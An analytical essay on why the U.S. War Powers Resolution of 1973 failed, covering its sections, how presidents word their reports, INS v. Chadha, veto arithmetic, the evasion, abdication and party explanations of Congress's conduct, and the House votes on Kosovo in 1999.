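# Why the War Powers Resolution Failed: Presidential Evasion, Congressional Abdication, and What Each Predicts for Decisions about AGI

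## What the War Powers Resolution requires

The *War Powers Resolution*, which the U.S. Congress enacted in 1973, is the main American statute on who decides whether the country fights. It requires a president to report to Congress within two days of sending forces into fighting, and to stop within about sixty days unless Congress has declared war or passed a law permitting that particular use of force. Despite its name, it is ordinary law, because Congress passed it as a joint resolution, which goes to the president to sign or veto. Many people call it the War Powers Act. Congress has never amended the text.

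### Korea, Vietnam and the veto of 1973

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and fund the armed forces, while Article II makes the president commander in chief. A 1787 draft gave Congress the power to "make" war, but James Madison persuaded the delegates to write "declare" instead, so that a president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, finds broad agreement in the early republic that military action beyond defence needed Congress's approval. He dates the rise of the rival view, that the president has wide freedom to start a war, to the Korean War. Harry Truman sent American forces to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress for authorization.

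Vietnam was a more mixed case. *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (Bridgeman 2020) recounts that presidents first sent military "advisors" on their own authority. In 1964 Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which the executive branch then used as a broad authorization for the whole war. The executive later hid a bombing campaign in Cambodia even from Congress. By 1973, legislators had seen presidents act alone and in secret, and had seen Congress vote for the larger war in terms loose enough to cover almost anything.

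Richard Nixon vetoed the bill on 24 October 1973. In his veto message to the House, *Vetoing House Joint Resolution 542* (White House, 1973), he accepted that Congress had a proper role in foreign affairs but objected to the bill's restrictions. He also claimed, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, that only a constitutional amendment could limit the president's power in this way. Both chambers overrode him on 7 November, by 284 to 135 in the House and 75 to 18 in the Senate (Today in Civil Liberties History, *Congress Overrides Nixon Veto*). The House total was four more than the 280 votes needed for two-thirds of the members voting. In *White House Statement About House Action Overriding the War Powers Resolution Veto*, Nixon (1973) warned that adversaries might now risk "future acts of international mischief".

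### The statute in order of operation

Section 2(c) states the policy that a president may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, under specific statutory authorization, or in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. The operative requirements are in the sections that follow.

Section 3 of the resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and regularly afterwards until they are out. It does not specify how many members he must consult or how far in advance.

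Then comes the report. Section 4(a) gives the president 48 hours to write to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, and three kinds of event trigger this duty:

- sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent (section 4(a)(1));
- sending forces equipped for combat into a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters, except for supply, repair or training (section 4(a)(2));
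- substantially enlarging a combat-equipped force already abroad (section 4(a)(3)).

The report must give the circumstances, the legal authority and the estimated scope and duration of the involvement. If the operation continues, the president must report again at least every six months.

Only section 4(a)(1), which covers actual or imminent hostilities, starts the sixty-day limit. A president who reports landing combat-equipped troops in a friendly country meets the requirement of section 4(a)(2) and faces no deadline. Whether the limit applies therefore depends largely on the meaning of "hostilities", which the statute leaves undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) quotes the House committee report on the original bill, whose drafters meant the word to cover even a standoff in which neither side has opened fire, provided that the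 danger of armed conflict is "clear and present". Administrations have since read the word far more narrowly.

Section 5(b) requires the president to end the use of force within sixty calendar days after he submits a section 4(a)(1) report or was required to submit one, whichever comes first. The sixty-day limit does not apply if Congress has authorized the operation, has extended the period by law, or is physically unable to meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The president can add up to thirty days by certifying in writing that the safety of the troops requires it while he withdraws them, but he may not use that time to continue the campaign.

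A president cannot stop the deadline by not sending a report, because it runs from the day the report is *due*. In the Iran war of 2026, American strikes began on 28 February, so a report was due by 2 March, and Donald Trump sent one that day. The deadline was sixty days later, on 1 May, and would have been the same if he had sent nothing.

Under section 5(b), inaction by Congress is supposed to end a war. The president needs a majority in each chamber to continue the fighting, so its opponents do not need a majority to stop it. Section 6 is meant to ensure that Congress votes in time. If a member introduces an authorizing measure at least thirty days before the deadline, a committee must send one such measure to the floor at least twenty-four days before the deadline, and the chamber must vote within three days after that. The other chamber then has its own timetable. Either chamber can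 set these dates aside, but only by a recorded vote, which shows which members chose to delay.

Under section 8(d), nothing in the War Powers Resolution grants the president any authority he would otherwise lack. The Congressional Research Service points out that this provision and section 2(c) are hard to reconcile with some people's reading of section 5(b), which is that presidents may wage war for any purpose for sixty days.

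Congress can act before the deadline. Section 5(c) requires the president to remove forces from unauthorized hostilities at any time "if the Congress so directs by concurrent resolution", a measure that both chambers pass without sending it to the president. Section 7 gives such resolutions a fast track too, allowing each chamber fifteen days in committee and three more to reach a floor vote. If the chambers agree on the text and neither votes to delay, the process takes at most 36 days.

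Finally, section 8(a) says that nobody may infer permission for hostilities from any law, including an appropriation, unless that law specifically authorizes them and states that it is meant as authorization under the War Powers Resolution. The same rule applies to treaties. Legislators can therefore vote to pay and supply soldiers who are already under fire without consenting to the war. The rule also means that members who want the war to continue have to vote for it openly.

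The statute contains no penalty for a president who ignores its requirements, and it assigns no enforcement role to the courts. Judges have mostly declined to rule on these disputes. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* describes the two usual obstacles: courts treat such disputes as political questions for the elected branches, and plaintiffs struggle to show standing, meaning a concrete injury they can trace to the government's action.

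### How presidents word their reports

Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, analysed the 105 unclassified 48-hour reports filed by the end of 2019 and judged that every president after Nixon had largely complied with the duty to report. But presidents avoid citing section 4(a)(1), the provision that starts the sixty-day deadline, since they would then concede that the sixty days have begun. They usually say they are reporting "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution. If they wrote "pursuant to" instead, they would come closer to conceding that the statute binds them.

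Only one of the 105 reports cites section 4(a)(1). Gerald Ford sent it on 15 May 1975, after American forces had gone in to recover the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized. The operation was already over, so citing the section did not constrain him. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* used a wider count of 168 reports up to March 2017 and found the same single case. There seems to be no newer published total. The live database behind Bridgeman's study, the War Powers Resolution Reporting Project's *War Powers Reporting by President, Purpose/Mission, and Domestic Legal Authority*, lists reports as late as 10 July 2026 but gives no total.

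The Iran letters of 2026 mostly keep to the pattern. In his 2 March report, Trump wrote that he had acted under his constitutional authority and was informing Congress "consistent with the War Powers Resolution" (White House, 2026). He used the same words on 1 May, the day of the deadline (Trump, 2026). But at a session that Brookings summarized in *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Bridgeman noted that the second letter expressly acknowledged that hostilities had begun on 28 February, which presidents of both parties had historically avoided doing. Trump claimed that a ceasefire had since ended the hostilities.

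Bridgeman's team applied the executive branch's own narrow interpretation of "hostilities" to the other, vaguely worded reports and found 37 more that should have started the sixty-day deadline, making 38 with Ford's. In 34 of the 38, the president relied on his constitutional powers alone. Seventeen of the operations lasted only a day or two, so the deadline never mattered in practice. In 19 of the other 21 reports, the president's only indication of how long the fighting would last was that the operation would end when the mission did. The next report to Congress is not due for six months, about four months after the sixty days have run out.

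Presidents have also divided one conflict into several. During the "Tanker War" of 1987 and 1988, when the US Navy was protecting Persian Gulf shipping from Iranian attack, Ronald Reagan sent six separate reports over nearly ten months. In each of the last three he said the incident was closed, so that any further clash would start a new sixty-day period. In 1993, Bill Clinton's administration argued that the limit did not apply in Somalia because it covered only "sustained" hostilities, not intermittent fighting.

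This wording has a political effect but no legal one, since the deadline runs from the date a report was due, whatever the president writes. Without an agreed starting date, there is no agreed day on which the president is in breach, and members of Congress who would rather avoid the question can say, with some justification, that the matter is unclear. But as participants in the Brookings session pointed out, Congress can determine when a report should have been filed, and it did so in its 1983 Lebanon resolution. The vagueness works only as long as Congress does not set the date, which makes it weaker evidence of presidential cunning than it first appears.

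### *Chadha* and the two kinds of resolution

Section 5(c) ran into a different problem, the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*. The case concerned an immigration law that let either chamber of Congress, acting alone, overturn the attorney general's decision to let a deportable person stay in the country. The Court ruled 7 to 2 for Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. According to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*, Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that such a "legislative veto" is itself a legislative act. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass legislation and then send it to the president.

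A concurrent resolution under section 5(c) meets the first of those conditions but not the second. Justice Byron White, dissenting in *INS v. Chadha*, counted the War Powers Resolution among the statutes that contained a legislative veto. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, hesitated to conclude that every such veto was unconstitutional and thought the answer might depend on context. There is a decent argument that war is a different context. In the immigration law, Congress had delegated a power to the executive and tried to keep a veto over its use, whereas the War Powers Resolution gives the president no power for a concurrent resolution to take back. No court has ruled on the point.

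Without waiting for a ruling, Congress soon passed a separate provision, section 1013 of a State Department authorization act, which gives fast-track treatment in the Senate to a *joint* resolution ordering forces out of unauthorized hostilities. Nobody doubts that such a resolution binds the president once it is law, but to become law it needs either the signature of the president who is fighting the war or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

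The older route remained in the statute, and in June 2026 both chambers passed a concurrent resolution under it for the first time, directing Trump to withdraw from hostilities with Iran. The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?* reported that legal experts considered the resolution's force "not settled law". ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the White House said it had "no significance". Doubt about the force of these resolutions affects both how presidents respond and how legislators vote. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* covered the Senate's rejection of another concurrent resolution in November 2026. Republican senator Thom Tillis, who had supported an earlier one, told CBS that this kind of resolution was "just a statement from Congress" and that he had already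 made his.

### The arithmetic of a veto

If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 of the 100 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives. Either 34 senators or 146 representatives can therefore block an override and let a war continue, even if the rest of Congress wants it stopped.

Even a heavy election defeat for the president's party can leave his opponents well short of these numbers. After the November 2026 midterms, Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* reported that from January 2027 the Democrats would hold 56 Senate seats, their largest majority there since 2011, and a projected 258 House seats. Even if they all voted together, they would still need 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto.

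Under section 5(b), by contrast, a president who accepts that the sixty days are running needs a majority in both chambers to continue, so a majority in either one can stop him by refusing. If he denies that they are running and Congress does not challenge him, his opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to stop him. The dispute over words like "hostilities" and "consistent with" is about which of these thresholds applies.

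The veto also protects a president only against new laws, so he cannot use it when Congress declines to pass an appropriation. The participants in the Brookings session listed refusing extra war funding among the tools Congress still has, along with restrictions like those it attached to money for the bombing of Cambodia in 1973. A president can fight for some time on money he already has, but not indefinitely if a majority in one chamber declines to vote him more.

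Congress may have been unable to enforce this law, because presidents denied that the deadline applied and just over a third of either chamber could sustain a veto. Or it may have been unwilling, because most legislators preferred to leave the decision, and the blame for it, with the president.

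## Two explanations of the failure and what each predicts

The *evasion explanation* is that presidents avoided, reinterpreted or defied a law that Congress meant to work. The *abdication explanation* is that the law failed because Congress itself was unwilling to make it work. John Hart Ely, a constitutional scholar and former dean of Stanford Law School, made the best-known case for abdication in a 1988 article, "Suppose Congress Wanted a War Powers Act That Worked", and then in a book, *War and Responsibility* (1993). He thought legislators had passed a repairable law and then declined to use it. Louis Fisher, a specialist in the separation of powers at the Congressional Research Service, thought instead that legislators had given their power away in the text of the law.

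### What legislators gain by not voting

Ely argues that since 1950 the two branches have together moved the decision to go to war from Congress to the president. According to *Power and Duty* (Coffman 1995), a review of Ely's book, Ely thought members of Congress did this to escape the "frightening" accountability that comes with such a decision.

Legislators have an incentive to avoid voting on a war because nobody knows at the start how it will end. Those who vote for a war that goes badly, or against one that proves short, inexpensive and popular, will have to defend their votes. Those who never vote can wait for the result and then applaud or complain. Political scientists call this *blame avoidance*, which means acting to escape responsibility for a bad outcome rather than to earn credit for a good one. Members say that it is the president's war, the president says that Congress consented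 by staying silent and funding it, and voters cannot tell whether their own representative had any part in it.

Ely drew his evidence mainly from Vietnam. Many members of Congress later said that Lyndon Johnson had tricked them into voting for the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which passed the House 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2. Ely rejected that excuse, as Bobbitt (1994) recounts in *War Powers*, because the transcript of the debate showed that at least some members understood how much power they were granting. Congress also kept voting money earmarked for the war and extending the draft, even after it repealed the resolution in January 1971. But Ely did not hold Congress responsible for everything. The Nixon administration falsified its records of the secret bombing of Cambodia, so even a conscientious Congress could not have reconstructed what had happened. He thought impeachment was the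 proper response to that falsification.

Ely compared the Congress of 1973 to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. Legislators expected to be tempted to avoid deciding on the next war, and they wrote the sixty-day limit to stop themselves. But somebody has to establish that the sixty days have begun. The president has no reason to do it, and Congress has very little, because once the deadline is running, every member must choose by a fixed date whether to authorize the war or let its legal basis lapse.

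Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser under Ronald Reagan, disagreed with Ely about whether Congress's behaviour was proper, but he described it in much the same way. In a passage that Coffman quotes, Sofaer wrote that Congress tends to allow presidents wide authority and then hold the executive responsible for initiatives that fail. He thought the Constitution intended this.

### The Kuwaiti tanker escorts of 1987 and 1988

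A good test of the idea came just before Ely's article appeared. During the war between Iran and Iraq, Kuwait asked for help protecting its shipping, and in July 1987 the US Navy began escorting eleven Kuwaiti tankers that Washington had re-registered under the American flag. The danger was clear, since an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate *Stark* with missiles in May, killing 37 sailors, and one of the tankers in the first convoy struck a mine. Reagan did not report to Congress when the escorts began. He sent the first of six separate reports in September, after American helicopters fired on an Iranian ship that was laying mines.

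The helicopters attacked on 21 September 1987. If hostilities began then, a report was due by 23 September and the sixty-day limit expired on about 22 November. Congress had set the start date of hostilities by law in its 1983 Lebanon resolution, but Reagan signed that law because it also let the Marines stay in Beirut for eighteen months. A similar law for the Gulf would have needed his signature again, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

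In September 1987 the Senate voted 50 to 41 to set aside a proposal to apply section 4(a)(1) to the Gulf, which would have started the sixty-day deadline. In October it voted 54 to 44 for a milder measure that asked for a report and promised a later vote but did not start the deadline, and even that never became law. More than a hundred members of the House sued Reagan, asking a federal judge to rule that he owed Congress the report that would start it. In *Lowry v. Reagan* the judge declined, reasoning that the suit grew out of disputes within Congress that members should settle there. Coffman lists the case among several in which courts refused to intervene, at least when the members suing fell short of a majority of both houses.

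By July 1988, when an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, Congress had passed no law authorizing or ending the escort operation. Reagan treated each clash as a closed incident, which fits the evasion explanation. But the operation was public from the first day, and a majority of senators chose the measure that did not start the deadline. Some of them may have supported the escorts and thought that, with a fixed date, Iran would know how long to hold out. That is a reasonable argument against a deadline, but it does not explain why they failed to authorize the escorts, which would have removed the deadline.

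Damrosch (1995), in *Constitutional Control over War Powers*, points to the leading bill of 1988, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn, Robert Byrd and John Warner. It would have brought the law closer to presidential practice by dropping the automatic deadline, so that forces stayed unless Congress passed a measure to remove them. Damrosch notes that Ely's title has no question mark, because he took it for granted that Congress wanted its own statute to work. She thought it was evident by 1988 that Congress didn't want it to work.

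### A judge to start the deadline

Since neither branch had a reason to start the sixty-day deadline, Ely proposed giving that job to the courts. Under the draft Combat Authorization Act at the end of his book, a member of Congress could sue if the president was fighting without authorization and had filed no proper report. The judge would decide whether American forces were in hostilities and whether Congress had authorized them, but not whether the war was wise. A ruling against the president would start the deadline. Members who wanted the war to continue would then have to vote for it by a known date, while opponents would only have to refuse. After such a ruling in the tanker case, the escorts would have needed authorization by late November to remain lawful, so the Senate's milder measure would not have been enough.

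This applied Ely's general theory of judicial review. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he compared a good judge to an antitrust regulator, who steps in when the market has stopped working but does not set prices. He thought elections stop working as a check on war when legislators leave no record for voters to judge.

Coffman doubted that this was a breakdown of the same kind. When a majority disenfranchises a minority, the minority cannot vote its way out, so a court has to help. Congress's failures over war, he argued, are "of the will, not the system", and voters who care about foreign policy can elect people who share their concern. But he also observed that voters find a silent surrender harder to assess than even a vaguely worded law, which offers an answer to his objection. A voter in 1988 who wanted to punish or reward a representative for the Gulf escorts had little basis for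 doing so. The objection still has some force, because if most voters do not much mind how their representatives handle war, a judge can force a vote and members will lose no support however they vote.

John Yoo, a law professor who had served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, questioned whether forced votes would lead to better decisions. His *War, Responsibility, and the Age of Terrorism* (2004) points out that Congress rushed into war with Mexico in the 1840s and with Spain in 1898, and that its authorization of Vietnam produced no lasting consensus. Congress can also err by staying out of a war worth fighting, and a process that slows every decision makes that error more likely. These are objections to Ely's remedy, and his account of why members avoid voting could be right even if more voting would do no good.

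### Fisher's case against the text

Fisher started from the compromise that the House and Senate reached in 1973. The House would have let a president fight for 120 days without authorization. The Senate wanted to list the only situations in which he could act alone, such as an attack on the United States or its forces, or the rescue of endangered Americans. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Declaring War*, it also wanted to require him to stop after thirty days unless Congress agreed. The negotiators dropped the Senate's binding list and settled on sixty days, extendable to ninety. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Fisher (2002) said that the compromise let a president go to war "at any time, in any place, for any reason".

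At the time, Representative William Green, who had earlier supported the resolution as a limit on the president, told the House that the final version expanded the president's power to make war. Thomas Eagleton, one of the original Senate sponsors, voted against that version. In a 1998 article summarised in The Wilson Quarterly, Fisher and David Gray Adler called for Congress to repeal the whole statute. Under their proposal, a president who had to act in an emergency would plead necessity to Congress and ask for retroactive approval. Congress could impeach him if he had acted without good reason.

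Fisher overstates the legal position. Section 8(d) counts against reading the sixty days as permission to use force, and the deadline runs whether or not the president files a section 4(a)(1) report, contrary to what Fisher told the Senate. His account is more accurate as a description of practice. A president who bombs a country for two weeks can say that he is well within the sixty days, and critics then have to explain why that is no defence.

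Fisher (2000), in *War and Spending Prerogatives*, argues that Congress behaved this way in peacetime too. He distinguishes delegation, where Congress leaves others to fill in the details of a policy, from abdication, which he defines as "transferring to others what belongs to you". He calls the War Powers Resolution "an abject surrender" and groups it with the budget reform of 1974. Congress presented both laws as ways to recover its position, but in his view both strengthened the president. He traces the habit to the 1930s. After the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 had shown Congress raising duties to satisfy lobbyists, legislators gave the president power to adjust tariffs by up to half through trade agreements. They also let him reorganize government agencies by a plan that took effect unless either chamber objected within sixty days. Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania complained in 1932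 that Congress would "fiddle around here all summer" and said that if the country had ever needed a Mussolini, it needed one then.

Fisher attributed the tariff law to Congress's embarrassment and self-doubt. Ely, by contrast, described legislators who know what they are doing and would vote if forced to. If Fisher is right, Congress will hand over power even when a vote carries little risk, because members do not believe that their institution can decide well, and a court order would not change that belief. Fisher wanted Congress to use the powers it already has, above all the *power of the purse*, its control over public money, which James Madison called the "most complete and effectual weapon" a constitution could give the people's representatives.

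### How presidents got round the law

Kelly (1993) writes in *Fixing the War Powers* that the legislators who passed the resolution pointed to a "power-usurping President" with a relatively clear conscience. A good deal of evidence supported them, beginning with Korea.

In 1945 Harry Truman promised the Senate that he would ask Congress to approve any agreement that committed American troops to the United Nations, and Congress wrote the promise into law. Five years later he sent troops to Korea under the UN's name without making one, so the requirement never applied. Fisher observes that no president has made such an agreement since. Truman avoided triggering the rule instead of breaking it, and presidents have used the same technique on section 4(a)(1).

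Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest account of why such moves succeed. In a 1988 article, "Why the President (Almost) Always Wins in Foreign Affairs", he named three causes that reinforce each other. The executive takes the initiative, because it has the information, the forces and a single person in charge. Congress acquiesces. The courts tolerate the result, by ruling for the president or declining to rule. Koh's account supports the evasion explanation only in part, since acquiescence by Congress is one of his three causes. But he attributed that acquiescence to short-sightedness, poor drafting and weak tools as well as lack of will, so a Congress with better tools might do better.

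Ruhl adds the role of government lawyers. In 1950 the State Department defended the Korean intervention with a list of 85 earlier uses of force, many of them small landings to protect Americans abroad or actions that Congress had authorized. In 1965 Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach advised Johnson that only something like "all-out war" needed Congress's approval. In 1994 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes the executive's binding legal opinions, proposed to judge an operation by its nature, scope and duration, and later opinions made that test easier to pass. Each time Congress did not object to an operation, the lawyers counted its silence as evidence that the president had been entitled to act. Because courts rarely hear these cases, an office that works for the president has been the main interpreter of the limits on his power.

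This mechanism is powerful and can work even against a Congress that sincerely wants to be consulted, but it doesn't explain the largest wars well. Dwight Eisenhower thought Truman had made a mistake in Korea and asked Congress in advance for resolutions on Formosa and the Middle East. *Delegating War Powers* (2024) points out that Congress authorized Vietnam, the 1991 Gulf War, Afghanistan and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the only major American wars in the sixty years to 2024. In those cases presidents asked Congress for permission, and it generally gave them broad authority.

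Presidential cunning also cannot explain why Congress failed to act afterwards. Fleischman (2012), in *A Functional Distribution of War Powers*, quotes Bobbitt's verdict that no president had agreed to comply with the resolution and "no Congress has ever taken steps to enforce it". The Lebanon law of 1983 is a partial exception. After the invasion of Iraq, Fisher himself came to blame presidential adventurism, a "supine Congress", an acquiescent judiciary, academic writing and the media.

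### Parties and the two-thirds vote

The evasion and abdication explanations both treat Congress as a body with one attitude. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006) that it rarely has one. Madison had expected members of Congress to defend its power because their own ambitions depended on it, but Levinson and Pildes argued that politicians' ambitions depend far more on their party. When the same party holds the presidency and Congress, its legislators share in the president's success and have little reason to check him. When different parties hold them, Congress and the president become rivals as Madison hoped, but because of party.

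The *structural explanation* is that party loyalty and the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto stop even a majority that wants to end a war. A president's party has seldom held fewer than the 34 Senate seats needed to sustain his veto. The system can fail even if no legislator is cowardly. Members of the president's party may support the war because they support him, and the rest may sincerely try to end it and lose.

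Some reform proposals start from this diagnosis. *A Different Approach to War Powers* (2026) suggests a constitutional amendment that would empower a special committee of Congress to act quickly on presidential requests to use force. Both parties have now seen a president from the other party ignore Congress, so the amendment might pass if it applied only to future presidents, since neither party can know whose president it would constrain.

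The structural explanation poorly explains a war that majorities in both parties would rather not vote on, or a long period in which the president's opponents control Congress but don't use that control against him. Democrats controlled both chambers throughout the tanker escorts. They could not have overridden a Reagan veto, but they could have formally stated that he was fighting without authorization, and the Senate rejected the proposal that came closest to doing so.

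### Whether Congress can simply withhold the money

A fourth group of writers denies that there is much to explain. In *Repealing the War Powers Resolution* (1991), Robert Turner treated the statute as an unconstitutional limit on the president that later presidents had every right to disregard. Eugene Rostow, who had testified against the bill in 1973, thought it misread constitutional history. In *Once More Unto the Breach*, he argued that the bill's sponsors had deceived the public by promising there would be no second Vietnam, since no statute can guarantee that the country will fight its wars wisely or win them.

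Yoo bases his version on the fact that the Constitution sets out steps for passing a law, making a treaty and appointing an official, but none for going to war. He reads "declare" war as meaning to announce a legal status. In the century before 1787, Britain fought eight significant wars and declared only one of them before the fighting began, and Parliament's real check was its control of funds. Madison told Virginia's ratifying convention that Congress's control of funds would be a sufficient check on the president. On this view, a Congress that keeps funding a war has chosen to allow it, so a statutory deadline is unnecessary. Fisher thinks the history is wrong, because the framers transferred to Congress the powers that English law gave the king, including declaring war and raising armies.

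The argument about money can be tested without settling the history. It runs together two decisions that need very different numbers of votes.

To stop the use of money it has already supplied, Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Fisher describes how Congress voted in June 1973 to cut off funds for the fighting in Southeast Asia, and Nixon vetoed the bill. The House voted 241 to 173 to override him, 35 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Soon afterwards a federal judge, Orrin Judd, ruled that Congress had never authorized the bombing of Cambodia, but his ruling never took effect. He thought a president should not be able to conduct a war with the support of "only one-third plus one of either House."

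If the president needs *new* money, however, a bare majority in either chamber can refuse him. Nixon faced this problem within days, because the new fiscal year began on 1 July 1973 and the government could not run without new appropriations. Congress wrote a ban on the bombing into the appropriations bills, and Nixon accepted a cutoff date of 15 August. The majority that had failed to override him got most of what it wanted six weeks later. But it had the unusual advantage that American ground troops had already left Vietnam and the prisoners of war were home, so nobody could accuse a member who voted for the cutoff of abandoning soldiers in the field.

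Members fear refusing money mainly because of that accusation. A supplementary request for war funds usually pays for fuel, ammunition and medical care for people already under fire. Leaders also tend to combine it with other spending that members want, such as military pay or disaster relief. Ruhl adds that members may worry about the vacuum a sudden withdrawal would leave, and the instability or humanitarian crisis that could follow. He also mentions reluctance to take political responsibility, and cites Ron Paul, a Republican representative who told the House in 1999 that too many colleagues wanted "the President to do the dirty work". Paul was not a neutral witness, because he constantly criticized American wars, but he served with the members he was describing.

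Presidents can also delay asking Congress for money. The ordinary defence budget already pays for the ships, the crews and the stock of missiles, so a war can begin without new funding. Annual spending laws let the Pentagon transfer several billion dollars between accounts, and the Feed and Forage Act of 1861 lets the armed forces run up bills for food, fuel, transport and medical supplies before Congress has provided the money. When presidents do request funds, they can describe the money as replacing what the forces have used. Tom Campbell, a former congressman who had studied under Ely, argued that appropriations do not amount to consent, since most modern wars are short and may be over before any funding vote.

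Withholding money is therefore a weak check on a war of a few weeks but potentially a strong one on a war of many months, which makes long wars useful for testing the two explanations. The veto can explain why a majority fails to end a war by statute, but not why the same majority votes the president more money to continue it. If members who oppose a war regularly vote to fund it when a majority could refuse, something other than the two-thirds rule must explain their votes, and blame avoidance is the obvious candidate. This inference is weaker when leaders have put the war money in a bill that keeps the whole government open.

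### Predictions for five situations

The table lists what each explanation predicts. It treats Ely and Fisher together except where they differ, and leaves out Turner and Yoo, whose view predicts that Congress will cut off funds when it really wants a war to stop.

| Situation | Evasion explanation | Abdication explanation | Structural explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president asks for a vote | Rare, since he prefers to act alone. When he does ask, members welcome it and decide on the merits. | Members delay, hope the need passes, or grant broad permission that leaves the choice with him. | Members divide by party, with his own side mostly in favour. |
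| The sixty-day limit lapses | He denies that it applied. Members of both parties try to enforce it. | Leaders schedule nothing, and members say that the law is unclear. | The opposition forces votes, and the president's party defeats them. |
| Symbolic and binding measures are both on offer | Opponents of the war vote for both. | Support falls as a measure comes closer to taking effect. | The party split is much the same on both. |
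| Members face no further election | No change, because the obstacle is the president. | They become readier to cast a clear vote, for the war or against it. | Those in the president's party become readier to break with him. |
| A majority has voted to stop | He ignores or vetoes the measure. The majority turns to the courts and the budget. | The majority treats the vote as enough and goes on funding the war. | His party sustains the veto. The majority refuses new money if it holds together. |

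The third row needs care because a measure that is binding on paper can be symbolic in practice. If everyone expects a veto that Congress cannot override, a member can vote to end a war knowing that it will continue. Ely's argument then predicts *more* support for the measure, since the vote pleases opponents of the war at no risk. The better test is a vote that a simple majority can make effective, such as a refusal of new funds. A measure's wording can also make it only a statement of opinion. Coffman notes that in the defence spending law for 1994, Congress declared that in most circumstances the president "should" not spend money on military operations in Haiti without its authorization. In September 1994, with an invasion of Haiti imminent, Republicans tried to pass a binding ban, but Congress took no further action.

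The three explanations agree on several outcomes. All of them predict that fighting will continue after the sixty-day limit, so a lapsed deadline alone doesn't favor any of them. They also predict that a war will survive a majority vote against it when a third of either chamber supports the president. The behavior of members close to retirement does little to distinguish abdication from structure, because a party disciplines its members largely through elections, and a retiring member escapes both the voters' blame and the party's punishment. The two explanations do differ on retiring members of the opposition. Ely's theory predicts that some of them will vote openly for a war they privately support, and party loyalty gives no reason to expect that.

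The columns also omit one kind of success. A president can decide against a war because he expects trouble in Congress, which political scientists call *anticipatory restraint*. *War Powers Reform* (2024) argues that congressional checks before and during crises work better than many reformers suppose. If so, the wars presidents fought are a skewed sample, because they are the cases in which presidents expected Congress to give way.

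## Kosovo in 1999, when the House would neither authorize the war nor stop it

Ronald Reagan never conceded that the tanker escorts had started the sixty-day deadline. The dates of the NATO air war against Yugoslavia in 1999 were much less in doubt, which makes it a better test of Congress. Kosovo was a region of Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. After Serbian forces drove thousands of them from their homes and peace talks failed, American and allied forces began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March.

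Bill Clinton reported to Congress two days later, using the customary phrase "consistent with the War Powers Resolution". His defense secretary, William Cohen, told a Senate committee on 15 April that the United States was "certainly engaged in hostilities", as Judge David Tatel noted in *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the war. The Justice Department's own opinion, *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000), accepted that the sixty days ran from 26 March to 25 May. The war ended on 10 June, sixteen days after the deadline.

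### The votes of March, April and May

The Senate voted to authorize the air strikes the day before they began. According to *Campbell v. Clinton* (1999), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the House voted 424 to 1 on 24 March to support the troops taking part. It did not vote on the war itself for another five weeks. Tom Campbell, a California Republican, then introduced two measures, one to withdraw American forces within thirty days and one to declare war. Both qualified for the War Powers Resolution's fast track, so House leaders could not ignore them. On 28 April the House voted on four measures: Campbell's two, a limit on ground troops and the Senate's authorization.

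| Date in 1999 | Chamber | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Senate | Authorize air strikes (concurrent resolution) | Passed 58–41 |
| 28 April | House | Bar money for ground troops unless Congress authorizes them (bill) | Passed 249–180 |
| 28 April | House | Withdraw within thirty days (concurrent resolution) | Failed 139–290 |
| 28 April | House | Declare war (joint resolution) | Failed 2–427 |
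| 28 April | House | Authorize air strikes (the Senate's concurrent resolution) | Failed 213–213 |
| 4 May | Senate | Authorize "all necessary force" (joint resolution) | Set aside 78–22 |
| 6 May | House | Emergency money for the war, first version | Passed 311–105 |
| 18 May | House | Emergency money, final version | Passed 269–158 |
| 20 May | Senate | Emergency money, final version | Passed 64–36 |

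Many supporters of the air war did not want to hold the April votes. ProPublica's *House Vote 99* lists 207 Democrats against and none in favor of the rule that brought the four measures to the floor, although votes on such rules usually follow party lines anyway. One member who wanted the bombing to continue complained in the Congressional Record (1999) that the Constitution "does not demand that we vote on the first three proposals".

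Only the declaration of war and the limit on ground troops could have become law. The other two measures were concurrent resolutions, and after *Chadha* the one on withdrawal probably would not have bound Clinton. One more yes vote on the authorization would have given him political support, but probably not the legal permission that the War Powers Resolution requires. Section 5(b) requires an authorization that Congress has "enacted", and a concurrent resolution is not a statute. Bill Young, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, said on 6 May that the April votes had let members "voice their opinion in resolutions that were not truly binding".

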